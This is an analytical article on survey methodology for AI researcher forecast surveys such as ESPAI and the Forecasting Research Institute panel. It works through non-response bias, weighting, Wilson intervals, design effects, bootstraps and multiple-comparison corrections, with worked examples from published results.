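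For the percentage of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 11 if it were not. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its results follow from 11.) With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the average number of "rapid" votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20, which is 35% of the panel. That is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer for someone with the same belief would be 11 votes, or 19%, because that is the more likely result.

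The same calculation can also convert a forecast back into a belief. Under titotal's assumptions, a panelist who forecasts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives rapid progress only about a 6% chance (19.3% + 66.7% × 0.056 = 23%). A panelist who trusts the panel's judgment less could make the same forecast but hold a very different belief.

Many panelists may not have answered the question as asked. The question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded panelists that they were forecasting votes. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If some panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress and others forecast the vote, the 23% averages answers to different questions. The institute corrected the report's wording, but that can't separate the two kinds of answers.

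The institute asked about votes because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, even if nobody can say objectively whether progress was "rapid". Karger, who also works on the panel, argued that asking about the group separates an expert's prediction from their own stubborn views. The institute maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the mistake affected one of the few questions about AI progress in general, which readers were especially likely to quote.

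The phrase "best match" was also a problem. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, points out in a comment on the post that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expects less progress than that would still have to treat "slow" as the closest description, so even a correct probability that "slow" fits best would not be the probability that the slow scenario happens.

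titotal recommends asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, then adding a question about the panel's votes that the institute can score later. The direct question would measure what experts believe, and the scored question would show how well they predict the panel. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists for timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Such dates are easier to interpret than vote shares, as long as the question asks when the scenario will happen and not when the panel will say that it has.

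## Researchers who did not respond, and weighting

Skipped questions hardly affected the 2023 ESPAI results, but 85% of the researchers with a working email address did not take the survey. If their views differ from those of the 2,778 who did, the published figures are biased, and the answers alone can't show by how much.

### Computing a response rate

Of the 20,066 email addresses that Grace and colleagues wrote to in 2023, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working ones. The response rate is therefore

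2,778 ÷ (20,066 − 1,607) = 2,778 ÷ 18,459 = 15.0%

The response rate depends on who is counted. Including the failed addresses lowers it to 13.8%, and including all of the roughly 21,800 authors whose names the team collected lowers it to 12.7%. Leaving out failed addresses is reasonable because the people they belonged to never received the invitation. But those people are still part of the population, and they may differ from the rest. For example, a university address often stops working when its owner moves to a company.

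In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. Their forecast for human-level machine intelligence came from only 289 people, or 11% of the authors contacted. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys to judge whether ESPAI 2023's 15% response rate is low. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%, so ESPAI 2023 did fairly well by that standard. This shows that the team ran a competent survey, but it doesn't rule out bias, because other large surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

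### When non-response causes bias

A low response rate does no harm if the people who respond hold the same views as those who don't. The bias in an average depends on how closely responding is linked to opinion:

bias = covariance of response propensity and opinion ÷ mean response propensity

A person's response propensity is their probability of taking the survey if invited. Its covariance with the opinion measure is positive when people with higher values on that measure are more likely to respond, and zero when the two are unrelated.

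Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers, of whom 30% see at least a 10% risk of an extremely bad outcome from AI:

| | Invited | Response propensity | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a 10% risk | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
| See a smaller risk | 7,000 | 13% | 910 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **15.1%** | **1,510** |

Among the respondents, 600 out of 1,510, or 39.7%, see at least a 10% risk, which is 9.7 percentage points above the true share. The formula gives the same result. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares and the difference in their propensities, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.0147, and dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.151 gives 0.097.

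If a larger payment raised both propensities by 35 points, to 55% and 48%, the covariance would stay the same but the bias would shrink to 2.9 points. If both groups responded at 4%, there would be no bias. So O'Donovan and colleagues' 4% response rate doesn't prove that their results are more biased than ESPAI's, although it makes a larger bias possible.

Worst-case reasoning worked well for skipped questions, but it is almost useless here because only 15% of the people with a working address responded in 2023. The 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance make up 5.7% of everyone with a working address (0.15 × 38%). If none of the people who didn't respond shared this view, the true share would be about 6%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%.

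Nobody believes either extreme. It is more informative to assume that people at or above some threshold are *r* times as likely to respond as people below it. If *s* is the share of respondents at or above the threshold, then

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

Applied to the 2023 answers about extremely bad outcomes, the formula gives:

| *r* | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
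|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, a sizeable minority of all researchers, about one in six, would still see at least a 10% chance. The median of 5% is more sensitive to self-selection. It falls once *r* passes 1.37 (57.8 ÷ 42.2), because fewer than half of researchers would then give 5% or more.

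### Looking up the people who stayed away

Researchers can't ask non-respondents for their opinions, but they can look up some facts about them. Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to make their best guesses about each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and work in industry or academia. Four groups stood out for responding less often than the survey's base rate:

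| Group | Response relative to the base rate | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| Asia | 84% | 13% |

The figure for women is rough because women made up around one in ten of each sample, or perhaps 40 respondents and 60 non-respondents.

A group's absence biases a result only if its members hold different views from those who responded. Industry has the lowest response rate of the four groups, but its respondents gave the same median extinction risk as academics, 5%. Citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts for HLMI. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Including more of them would probably lower the average risk slightly, but there are too few women in the field to change it much.

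Researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia are the clearest case of a group that differs in both response rate and answers. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave the higher median extinction risk mentioned above. If they made up 40% of the people invited, their response rate, at 84% of the base rate, would reduce their share of respondents to 33.6%. The missing 6.4 percentage points would make the HLMI forecast roughly 0.7 years too late (0.064 × 11). AI Impacts points out that this bias makes AI look further away and less risky, the opposite of what critics suspect.

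Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2019 using a multiple regression, which estimates the link between each characteristic and responding while holding the others constant. This helps when characteristics overlap, for example if highly cited researchers often work in industry. Respondents had a lower h-index than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) In both surveys, then, senior people and company researchers were less likely to respond.

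Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 (24%) responded. Of these respondents, 14% had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of the non-respondents. The difference was statistically significant on its own but not in the regression, which had only 84 respondents. A shortage of people with undergraduate degrees from Asia would make this group's forecasts too late in both years. It would have less effect on the change between the years, because the team compared the same individuals.

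All these comparisons use characteristics that appear on a web page, so they cannot distinguish an academic who finds talk of AI catastrophe absurd from one who is very worried about it.

### How weighting works

When a group is underrepresented, an analyst can count each of its members more heavily. In *post-stratification*, the analyst divides respondents into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

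weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the respondents

Here is an invented survey in which industry researchers responded less often than academics:

| | Share of people invited | Share of respondents | Weight | See at least a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Industry | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 30% |

Without weights, 37.5% of respondents see at least a 10% risk (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 30%). Weighting each group by its share of the people invited gives 36% (0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 30%). The correction is small, even though academics were twice as likely to respond, because the two groups' percentages differ by only 10 points.

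Weighting also makes the result a little noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the weights in the table, 2,778 respondents would be about as informative as 2,480 unweighted ones.

The method needs the figures in the first column of the table, but there is no census of AI researchers to take them from. The ESPAI team could estimate them from the two samples it looked up. If 25% of respondents and 43% of non-respondents worked in industry, industry's share of everyone invited would be about 40% (0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 43%). But this estimate would be subject to sampling error and to any mistakes in guessing people's employers. Estimates for finer groups, such as senior women in industry in Asia, would be based on a handful of people.

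A more serious limit is that weighting assumes the respondents in each group represent the non-respondents in that group. Suppose that 20% of industry researchers see at least a 10% risk, and that these people are twice as likely to respond as their colleagues. They then make up 33% of the industry respondents. A weight of 1.6 applies equally to worried and unworried respondents, so the share stays at 33%. To correct it, the analyst would need to know the true share of industry researchers who are worried, which the survey was meant to measure.

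Neither Grace and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe weighting their respondents, so each person apparently counts equally. ESPAI does give its two date formats equal weight, but this adjusts for how the team asked, not for who answered. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

The calculation for Asia suggests that weighting ESPAI by the four characteristics would probably change the results little. A weighted version would still be worth publishing next to the unweighted one, so that readers could see the size of the correction.

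### Were worried researchers likelier to respond?

The suspicion that matters most for the extinction figures is that researchers' opinions may have affected whether they responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the exaggeration as fact in its headline, but its subtitle says only that the 2023 survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective".

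A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the survey's results on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey. The commenter also thought that the loaded subject made bias especially likely.

Someone else replied that even a twofold difference in response would be surprising, because views about AI risk are only indirectly connected to the decision to take a survey. Many other things, such as free time and interest in the money, also influence that decision, and they can't all have large effects. They pointed out that the largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5-fold, and guessed that if 40% of respondents were concerned, the true share might be 30% or 50%. For a 1.5-fold difference, the formula for the true share gives 31% or 50%, depending on which group responds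 more.

This is a sensible starting point, but a person's opinion of a survey's subject could affect whether they respond more than their job or seniority does. A 1.5-fold difference is also enough to lower the median for extremely bad outcomes to below 5%. The reply gives much more reason to trust the estimated size of the worried minority than to trust the median.

Grace answers the suspicion in the AI Impacts *FAQ* with several kinds of evidence.

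The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most recipients couldn't have decided whether to respond on the basis of the extinction questions. That makes a large boycott over those questions unlikely. But people who find the future of AI interesting may be more likely to accept such an invitation, and they may also take AI's dangers more seriously. The emails also named some of the survey's researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so anyone who looked further could have guessed that there would be questions about risk.

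In 2022, Grace informally tested the effect of the institutions by sending invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the logos produced response rates of 8 to 9% before the later reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email. Similar rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded. A logo could attract 50 worried researchers and put off 50 sceptics without changing the rate. Comparing the answers received under each logo would be a better test.

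In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts were much less famous, yet that year's survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. This further suggests that recognition of the organisers isn't the main source of that figure, unless some other bias happened to produce it in 2016.

**Participants were paid.** The $50 reward gives people a reason to respond unrelated to their views on AI. It should reduce the influence of enthusiasts, and the pilot showed that it attracted respondents. Still, 85% of people did not respond. The reward probably matters less to well-paid company researchers, which could help explain their low response rate. In some countries, the payment service allowed only donations to charity.

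The pilot could also show whether payment changes the results. The team randomly assigned about 1,000 email addresses to a paid group and another 1,000 or so to an unpaid group, so any difference in the average answers beyond chance would come from the offer. The comparison would have to use only the answers that arrived before the team extended the reward to everyone. If the unpaid volunteers were clearly more worried, then researchers' opinions would be affecting whether they respond, and payment would have reduced that bias.

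**Few people left after seeing the questions.** Grace also treats the 95% completion rate as evidence about people who never started. She argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others should have quit when they reached those questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone halfway through a 16-minute survey has a $50 reason to finish, while someone who deletes the invitation has put in very little effort. The argument is also weaker for 2022, when 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished, according to Grace and colleagues.

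The 15% of people who looked at the questions but answered none could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If the 2,778 respondents are the other 85%, roughly 490 people left without answering. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%, and the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. Their absence could therefore have affected the median only if nearly all of them were sceptics, which is hard to believe because many probably left before extinction came up.

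**People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median for extinction, 5%.** This is also evidence about self-selection. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread a warning, so a large turnout of campaigners can't have produced the median.

This is Grace's best evidence, but it deals with only half of the problem. Researchers who dismiss the whole subject have probably thought little about it too. If they also tend to ignore surveys about the future of AI, they are missing from this subgroup as well as from the full sample, and the subgroup's median would also be too high. The result also covers only the median, so highly engaged respondents could still raise the mean or the share who gave at least 10%.

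### How large the known groups are

AI safety researchers have the most obvious motive to respond, and Grace accepts that they probably do so more often. She estimates an upper limit on their number from the 10.3% of respondents who said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, an answer that nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose. Suppose that everyone in this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Removing them all would lower the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 38% to 31% ((38 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7). The share giving at least 5% would fall to 53%, so the median would stay at 5%.

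However, 10.3% understates how engaged the sample was. According to Grace and colleagues' preprint, 1,113 respondents, about 41% of those who answered the question about long-run outcomes, had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought. That much interest may have been normal for AI researchers in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Without the same figure for non-respondents, nobody can tell whether engaged people were overrepresented.

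In 2024, the team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they declined. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands of people. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks this suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high.

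If it were 10%, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if none of them saw a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the true share would be about 35% instead of 38%. But 12 volunteers are no basis for an estimate. People who explain a refusal probably have stronger opinions than those who ignore the email. Grace notes that "I don't have time" can also reflect an opinion, since a more worried person might have found the time.

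None of these groups is large enough by itself to bring the median below 5%, but together they could be. If the 10.3% are removed and the 8.5% are then counted as sceptics, the share giving at least 5% falls to about 48%. This combination is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that none of the most engaged respondents belong in the sample and that everyone who declined because of their opinions was a sceptic, though some may have declined for the opposite reason.

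### Getting answers from non-respondents

The team could also compare early and late respondents, using data it already has. It sent most people four reminders between October 17 and 23, 2023. People who responded only after the last one almost didn't respond, so their answers may be a rough guide to the views of those who never did. If estimates of risk fell steadily from the earliest respondents to the latest, the published figures would probably be too high. A flat pattern would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people who need four reminders may still differ from people who ignore them all.

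Another comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering them more money, such as $100 each. If half responded, the worst-case range for a reported share of 38% would narrow from 6–91% to 19–69%. The rewards would then cost $200,000, compared with about $139,000 in 2023. Nobody knows whether $100 would persuade half the researchers to respond.

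Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The cheapest way would be to finish the normal survey, then follow up with a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents, offering them large payments to answer a very short questionnaire. Suppose nearly all of them answered and 30% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in the normal survey. The estimate for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 31%. The follow-up would largely determine this estimate because non-respondents make up 85% of the people invited.

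## Statistical inference from small, specialised samples

Pollsters usually calculate a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. This works if the respondents are a random draw from the population, answer independently of each other and make up only a small part of that population. There must also be enough answers, and they can't be too skewed. The formula still produces an interval when these conditions aren't met, and surveys of AI researchers break most of them to some degree.

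### Random selection

In the 2026 interview study by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The simple formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 80% plus or minus 16 points, but it works poorly with so few people. If all 25 had agreed, the interval would be exactly 100% to 100%, even though a sample of 25 would still leave some uncertainty.

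The *Wilson interval* is better for small samples. It contains every population share that would make the observed count reasonably likely:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 25 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. For 25 out of 25, it runs from 87% to 100%.

It is hard to say which population the 61% to 91% range describes. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. Of the 25 who agreed, 7 came from a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion", 8 from conference workshops on related topics, and 10 from professional contacts and referrals. The group includes five PhD students and a startup founder. The team also asked early participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. This is a good way to find varied arguments, but it makes the sample even less like a random draw.

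The total also depends on how many people the team recruited from each kind of employer. Suppose all 11 current and former researchers at leading AI companies were among the 20, along with 9 of the other 14 participants. In a population where only 5% have worked at such companies, the same rates within each group would give 66% instead of 80%. The Wilson formula can't correct for this, because it uses only the numbers 20 and 25.

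An extreme example of self-selection comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a slightly modified version of ESPAI's extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper lists several possible reasons for the gap, including the two years between the surveys and a change in wording, but an obvious one is that the audience chose to attend a discussion of existential risk. A larger audience would have narrowed the interval around 50.5% without making it a better estimate of the views of people who did not attend.

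ESPAI 2023 didn't use a random sample either, because the team invited every author whose address it could find. Its intervals therefore treat the respondents as a random sample of those invited. Critics disagree about the likely direction of the error. Some suspect that worried researchers responded more often, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

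Comparisons between question formats have a much firmer basis, because the survey software assigned the formats at random. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed-probabilities framing had a coefficient of −0.570 (standard error 0.195) in a regression on the logarithm of the predicted wait for human-level machine intelligence. The framing therefore shortened the predicted wait by about 43%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 61%. (The paper gives the reduction as 57%, but a coefficient of −0.570 means that the wait was 57% as long.) The interval fairly describes the effect among people who took the survey, whatever their reasons for taking it.

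### Independent answers

If five researchers share an office, read the same papers and talk about AI timelines over lunch, their five answers contain less information than those of five strangers. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of respondents in each group of colleagues, and *r* is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. The value of *r* is 0 if colleagues' answers are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if colleagues all give the same answer. The effective sample size is the total number of respondents divided by the design effect.

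Suppose the 25 interviewees came from five groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers within a group. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 25 people provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 80% widens from 61–91% to roughly 51–94%.

Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. If the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023 belonged to groups of 100, such as big companies or national research communities, a correlation of only 0.05 would give a design effect of 5.95. The effective sample size would be 288, about the same as the number of forecasts in the 2019 survey.

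These correlations are invented. Grace and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Field and colleagues don't report an estimate of *r*, so nobody knows by how much their intervals are too narrow. The interview study gives reasons to think *r* is above zero. Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views. Those at leading AI companies described regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged, while one PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both environments would make colleagues' stated opinions more alike.

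ESPAI's respondents also probably include co-authors, because the team invited everyone it could reach. The team could estimate *r* by checking whether co-authors give more similar forecasts than two authors picked at random.

### A large share of a small population

The standard formula assumes that the population is far larger than the sample. If a sample covers much of its population, there are fewer unobserved people left to be wrong about, and the analyst can multiply the standard error by the *finite-population correction*:

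√((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

For ESPAI 2023, *N* is the 18,459 working addresses and *n* is the 2,778 respondents, so the factor is √(15,681 ÷ 18,458), or about 0.92. A random sample of this size would justify intervals about 8% narrower than the standard ones. If everyone had responded, the factor would be 0, because there would be no sampling error.

The finite population correction is of little use here because the 2,778 respondents selected themselves. For example, 38% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The correction reduces the margin of error on that figure from 1.8 to 1.7 percentage points, which only makes the result look more exact. If people with this view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 29%, which is 9 points lower.

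The correction would also be wrong for most claims that people base on the survey. The 18,459 addresses belong to people who published at six venues in 2022. Claims about AI researchers as a whole, or about next year's authors, concern a larger population, so the correction would not be appropriate even if the sample were random.

### Skewed answers

One answer can determine the mean of a small, skewed sample. In 2019, 20 people estimated the number of years until there would be a 90% chance that AI could prove publishable mathematical theorems. The median was 45 years and the mean was 3,067, but the mean would be 70 without the largest answer, which was 60,000.

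A *bootstrap* shows how unstable such a mean is. The analyst treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws a new sample of the same size from it, with replacement, so some people appear twice or more and others not at all. The analyst then calculates the new sample's mean, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. In the theorem example, about 36% of the redrawn samples leave out the person who answered 60,000, and their means are mostly below 100 years. Another 38% include that person once, and their means are around 3,000 years. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 9,000 years, the mean when that person appears three times.

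Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used this method with 10,000 draws for the combined forecasts of the 2016 ESPAI. A single huge answer affects these forecasts much less because they average probabilities instead of years. In every draw, the team kept each respondent's three numbers together because they are strongly related. Redrawing them separately would have made the sample look up to three times as large as it was. Keeping them together does not, however, account for similarities between respondents who are colleagues.

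A bootstrap also can't produce opinions that are missing from the sample. Some of the 2016 milestones had as few as 24 answers. If 5% of researchers hold an extreme view about a milestone, there is a 29% chance that none of 24 randomly chosen respondents holds it (0.95²⁴). The view then appears in none of the 10,000 bootstrap draws, and the interval is too narrow.

Another option is to use a statistic that extreme answers can't affect as much. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the answers at each end, commonly 20%, and averages the rest. Take these ten answers, in years:

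5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50, 100, 5,000

The ordinary mean is 526. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest leaves six answers with a mean of 24, and it would still be 24 if the last answer were 100,000,000. *Yuen's test* compares the trimmed means of two groups:

*T* = (trimmed mean 1 − trimmed mean 2) ÷ √(*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d* = (*n* − 1) × *s*² ÷ (*h* × (*h* − 1))

For each group, *n* is the number of answers before trimming and *h* the number after. The variance *s*² is calculated from all *n* answers, after replacing each trimmed answer with the nearest remaining one. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test, which calculates the p-value from resampled data instead of a standard table. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, the wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). The wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, with a wider interval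 of 13 to 62 years.

For a median, the analyst can read an interval directly from the sorted answers. The 95% limits are the answers at approximately these positions:

*n*/2 − 0.98 × √*n* and *n*/2 + 1 + 0.98 × √*n*

With 49 answers, this gives the 18th and the 32nd. The method works for any amount of skew because it depends only on the order of the answers. It still assumes a random sample.

This method casts more doubt on the published median of 10% for ESPAI's 2023 question about human inability to control AI. With 661 answers, the interval runs from about the 305th answer to the 357th. Since 51.4% of participants gave 10% or more, about 321 gave less, so the 305th answer is below 10%. Sampling error could therefore put the true median below 10% even without the missing answers discussed earlier.

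### The same 49 people three years later

When a forecast changes between two surveys, researchers may have changed their minds, or different people may have responded. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by recontacting the 2016 participants. Of the 84 who replied, 49 had HLMI forecasts that the team could match across both years. The team kept the 2016 definition of HLMI, dates and probabilities for this group.

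Matching each person's answers across two surveys makes a small sample more informative because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's two forecasts correlate at 0.5, a panel of 49 measures a change in the average as precisely as two separate surveys of 98 people each.

The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, and the later parts of the curve moved even further:

| Probability of HLMI | 2016 answers | 2019 answers |
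|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 |

The team used randomisation tests to check whether chance could explain the shift. If nothing had changed, the labels "2016" and "2019" would be interchangeable. The team therefore shuffled the labels many times and counted how often the gap between the two combined curves was at least as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.10 when the gap was measured by the area between the curves. It was 0.11, or 0.06 in a one-sided version, when measured by the widest vertical gap, which was 18.7 percentage points around 2075. The change is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

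This null result doesn't show that the 49 people kept the same opinion. A shift of 14 years would be important if it were real, but the test had little chance of confirming one. A p-value of 0.10 puts the observed shift about 1.64 standard errors from zero. By a rough calculation, if the true shift were that size, a repeat with 49 people would reach significance about 37% of the time, and an 80% chance would require around 140 matched people.

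Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that the small panel probably explains the lack of significance, and they call for larger panels. But in their conclusion they also describe the forecasts as stable, which the panel can't establish. An interval for the change would have been more useful than the p-values, because it would show which shifts the data rule out. It would probably include both no change and a delay of well over 14 years.

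Answers seem to have changed differently in the two halves of the panel. The 22 people in the fixed-years format became more sceptical, and their average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. A separate test on their answers gave p = 0.026. Among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities format, the median waits for a 10% and a 90% chance each rose by three years, while the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40. The p-value for this group was 0.86.

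These results do not show that only the first half changed. Similar underlying changes can easily produce one significant and one non-significant result, and a rough comparison of the two test statistics gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the halves. Testing two halves also roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm. Halving the 0.05 threshold to correct for this gives 0.025, which the fixed-years result narrowly misses.

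Other surveys are better evidence about the wider field. The 289 people who were new to the survey in 2019 had a 50% date of 2060, close to the 2058 the team calculated for the full 2016 sample with the same method. The newcomers were asked about a somewhat easier milestone, but ESPAI 2022 used the original definition and its 50% date was also 2060. If the 49 people did become more sceptical, this change probably wasn't shared by most of their colleagues.

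### Thirty-nine comparisons

At a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 tests gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. In an appendix to their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues apply Yuen's test to 39 questions from 2022 and 2023: HLMI, FAOL, 32 tasks, four named occupations and the occupation that each participant expected to be among the last automated. Thirteen of the p-values are below 0.05, compared with about two expected by chance if no opinions had changed.

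The simplest adjustment is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 39 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0013, and only the change in HLMI remains significant. The preprint gives this change a p-value of 0, which is impossible. The 0 probably means that chance produced such a large difference in none of 5,000 redrawn samples, since all the other p-values in the appendix are multiples of 0.0002.

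Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm among all 39 tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/39, the second with 0.05 × 2/39 and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one below its limit. In this appendix the sixth p-value, 0.0072, is below its limit of 0.0077, and no later one passes. The accepted changes are for HLMI, FAOL, retail salespeople, AI researchers, bestselling fiction and translating speech in a new language.

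A test-by-test correction also leaves out the fact that the wait became shorter in all 13 results. If they were false alarms, about half should have shown a longer wait. It is therefore much more certain that expectations moved earlier in general than that they did for any particular task.

Part of this change may only reflect the roughly 14 months between the surveys. The appendix doesn't indicate whether the team adjusted for this gap. If it compared the numbers of years respondents entered, someone who expected a milestone in 2035 both times would appear to have shortened their forecast by 1.2 years. Only five of the 13 intervals, those for HLMI, FAOL, bestselling fiction, AI researchers and the last occupation, lie entirely above 1.2 years. The 12.5-year change for HLMI is far too large to be explained by the time between surveys.

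How strict a correction should be depends on which tests should be grouped together. If the team had named HLMI and FAOL as its two main questions in advance, the threshold for each would be 0.025, and both results would be significant. Choosing those two after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the correction.

Applying corrections mechanically can also discard real effects. The Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, would leave no significant predictors in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 regressions, not even question format, which has a p-value of about 0.004. But the team assigned the formats at random, and ESPAI found the same effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is much better evidence than a p-value from one survey. Researchers who studied in Asia also gave shorter timelines in other surveys, but the result for people with no recorded familiarity with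 AI safety has no such support.

The choice of test creates further chances for false positives. When Zhang and colleagues jointly compared all the milestone forecasts from 2016 and 2019, the difference was significant at the 1% level when measured by the area between curves, but not when measured by the widest gap. They published both results; reporting only the first would have suggested a clear finding.

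### A precise average of divided opinions

The interval around ESPAI's combined HLMI forecast was visibly narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this in a caption to the larger sample, not to agreement among the respondents. The same happened with the extinction question. In 2022, 149 answers gave a mean of 15.7% with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 19.2%. In 2023, 1,321 answers gave a mean of 16.2% with an interval from 15.0% to 17.4%. The interval shrank by almost two thirds, but the standard deviation of the answers went from 22 to 23 points, so the respondents disagreed as much as before.

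Published charts and summaries contain at least three kinds of range, which are easy to confuse:

| Range | Example from ESPAI 2023 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for an average | mean extinction risk, 15.0% to 17.4% | how precisely the sample estimates the average |
| Middle half of respondents | full automation by 2048, 1% to 60% | how much people disagree |
| Two dates on the combined curve | HLMI, 2031 (20%) to 2110 (80%) | people's own doubts and their disagreement combined |

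Only the first range narrows towards zero width as more people respond. The second, from Adamczewski's pooled analysis, would still be 1% to 60% in a survey of 100,000 researchers with the same mix of opinions.

The third gives the same result when everyone in a group is unsure as when its members are certain of different answers. Suppose half of one group is certain HLMI will arrive in 2040 and the other half is certain it will arrive in 2100, while everyone in a second group sees an even chance of either date. The combined curves are identical, although new evidence might change many minds in the second group and few in the first. Readers need to see individual forecasts to tell the two cases apart, so the ESPAI team draws a random selection of them behind the combined curve.

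Respondents may underestimate how much they disagree. When ESPAI asked 671 participants how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Very small groups of experts

Some questions concern only a few dozen people in the world, such as those who train the largest models at a particular company. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies about automating AI research that had 8 and 5 participants. If five participants are drawn at random, even the range from their lowest to their highest answer has only a 94% chance of containing the population median. Researchers can do more useful things with such data than calculate an interval.

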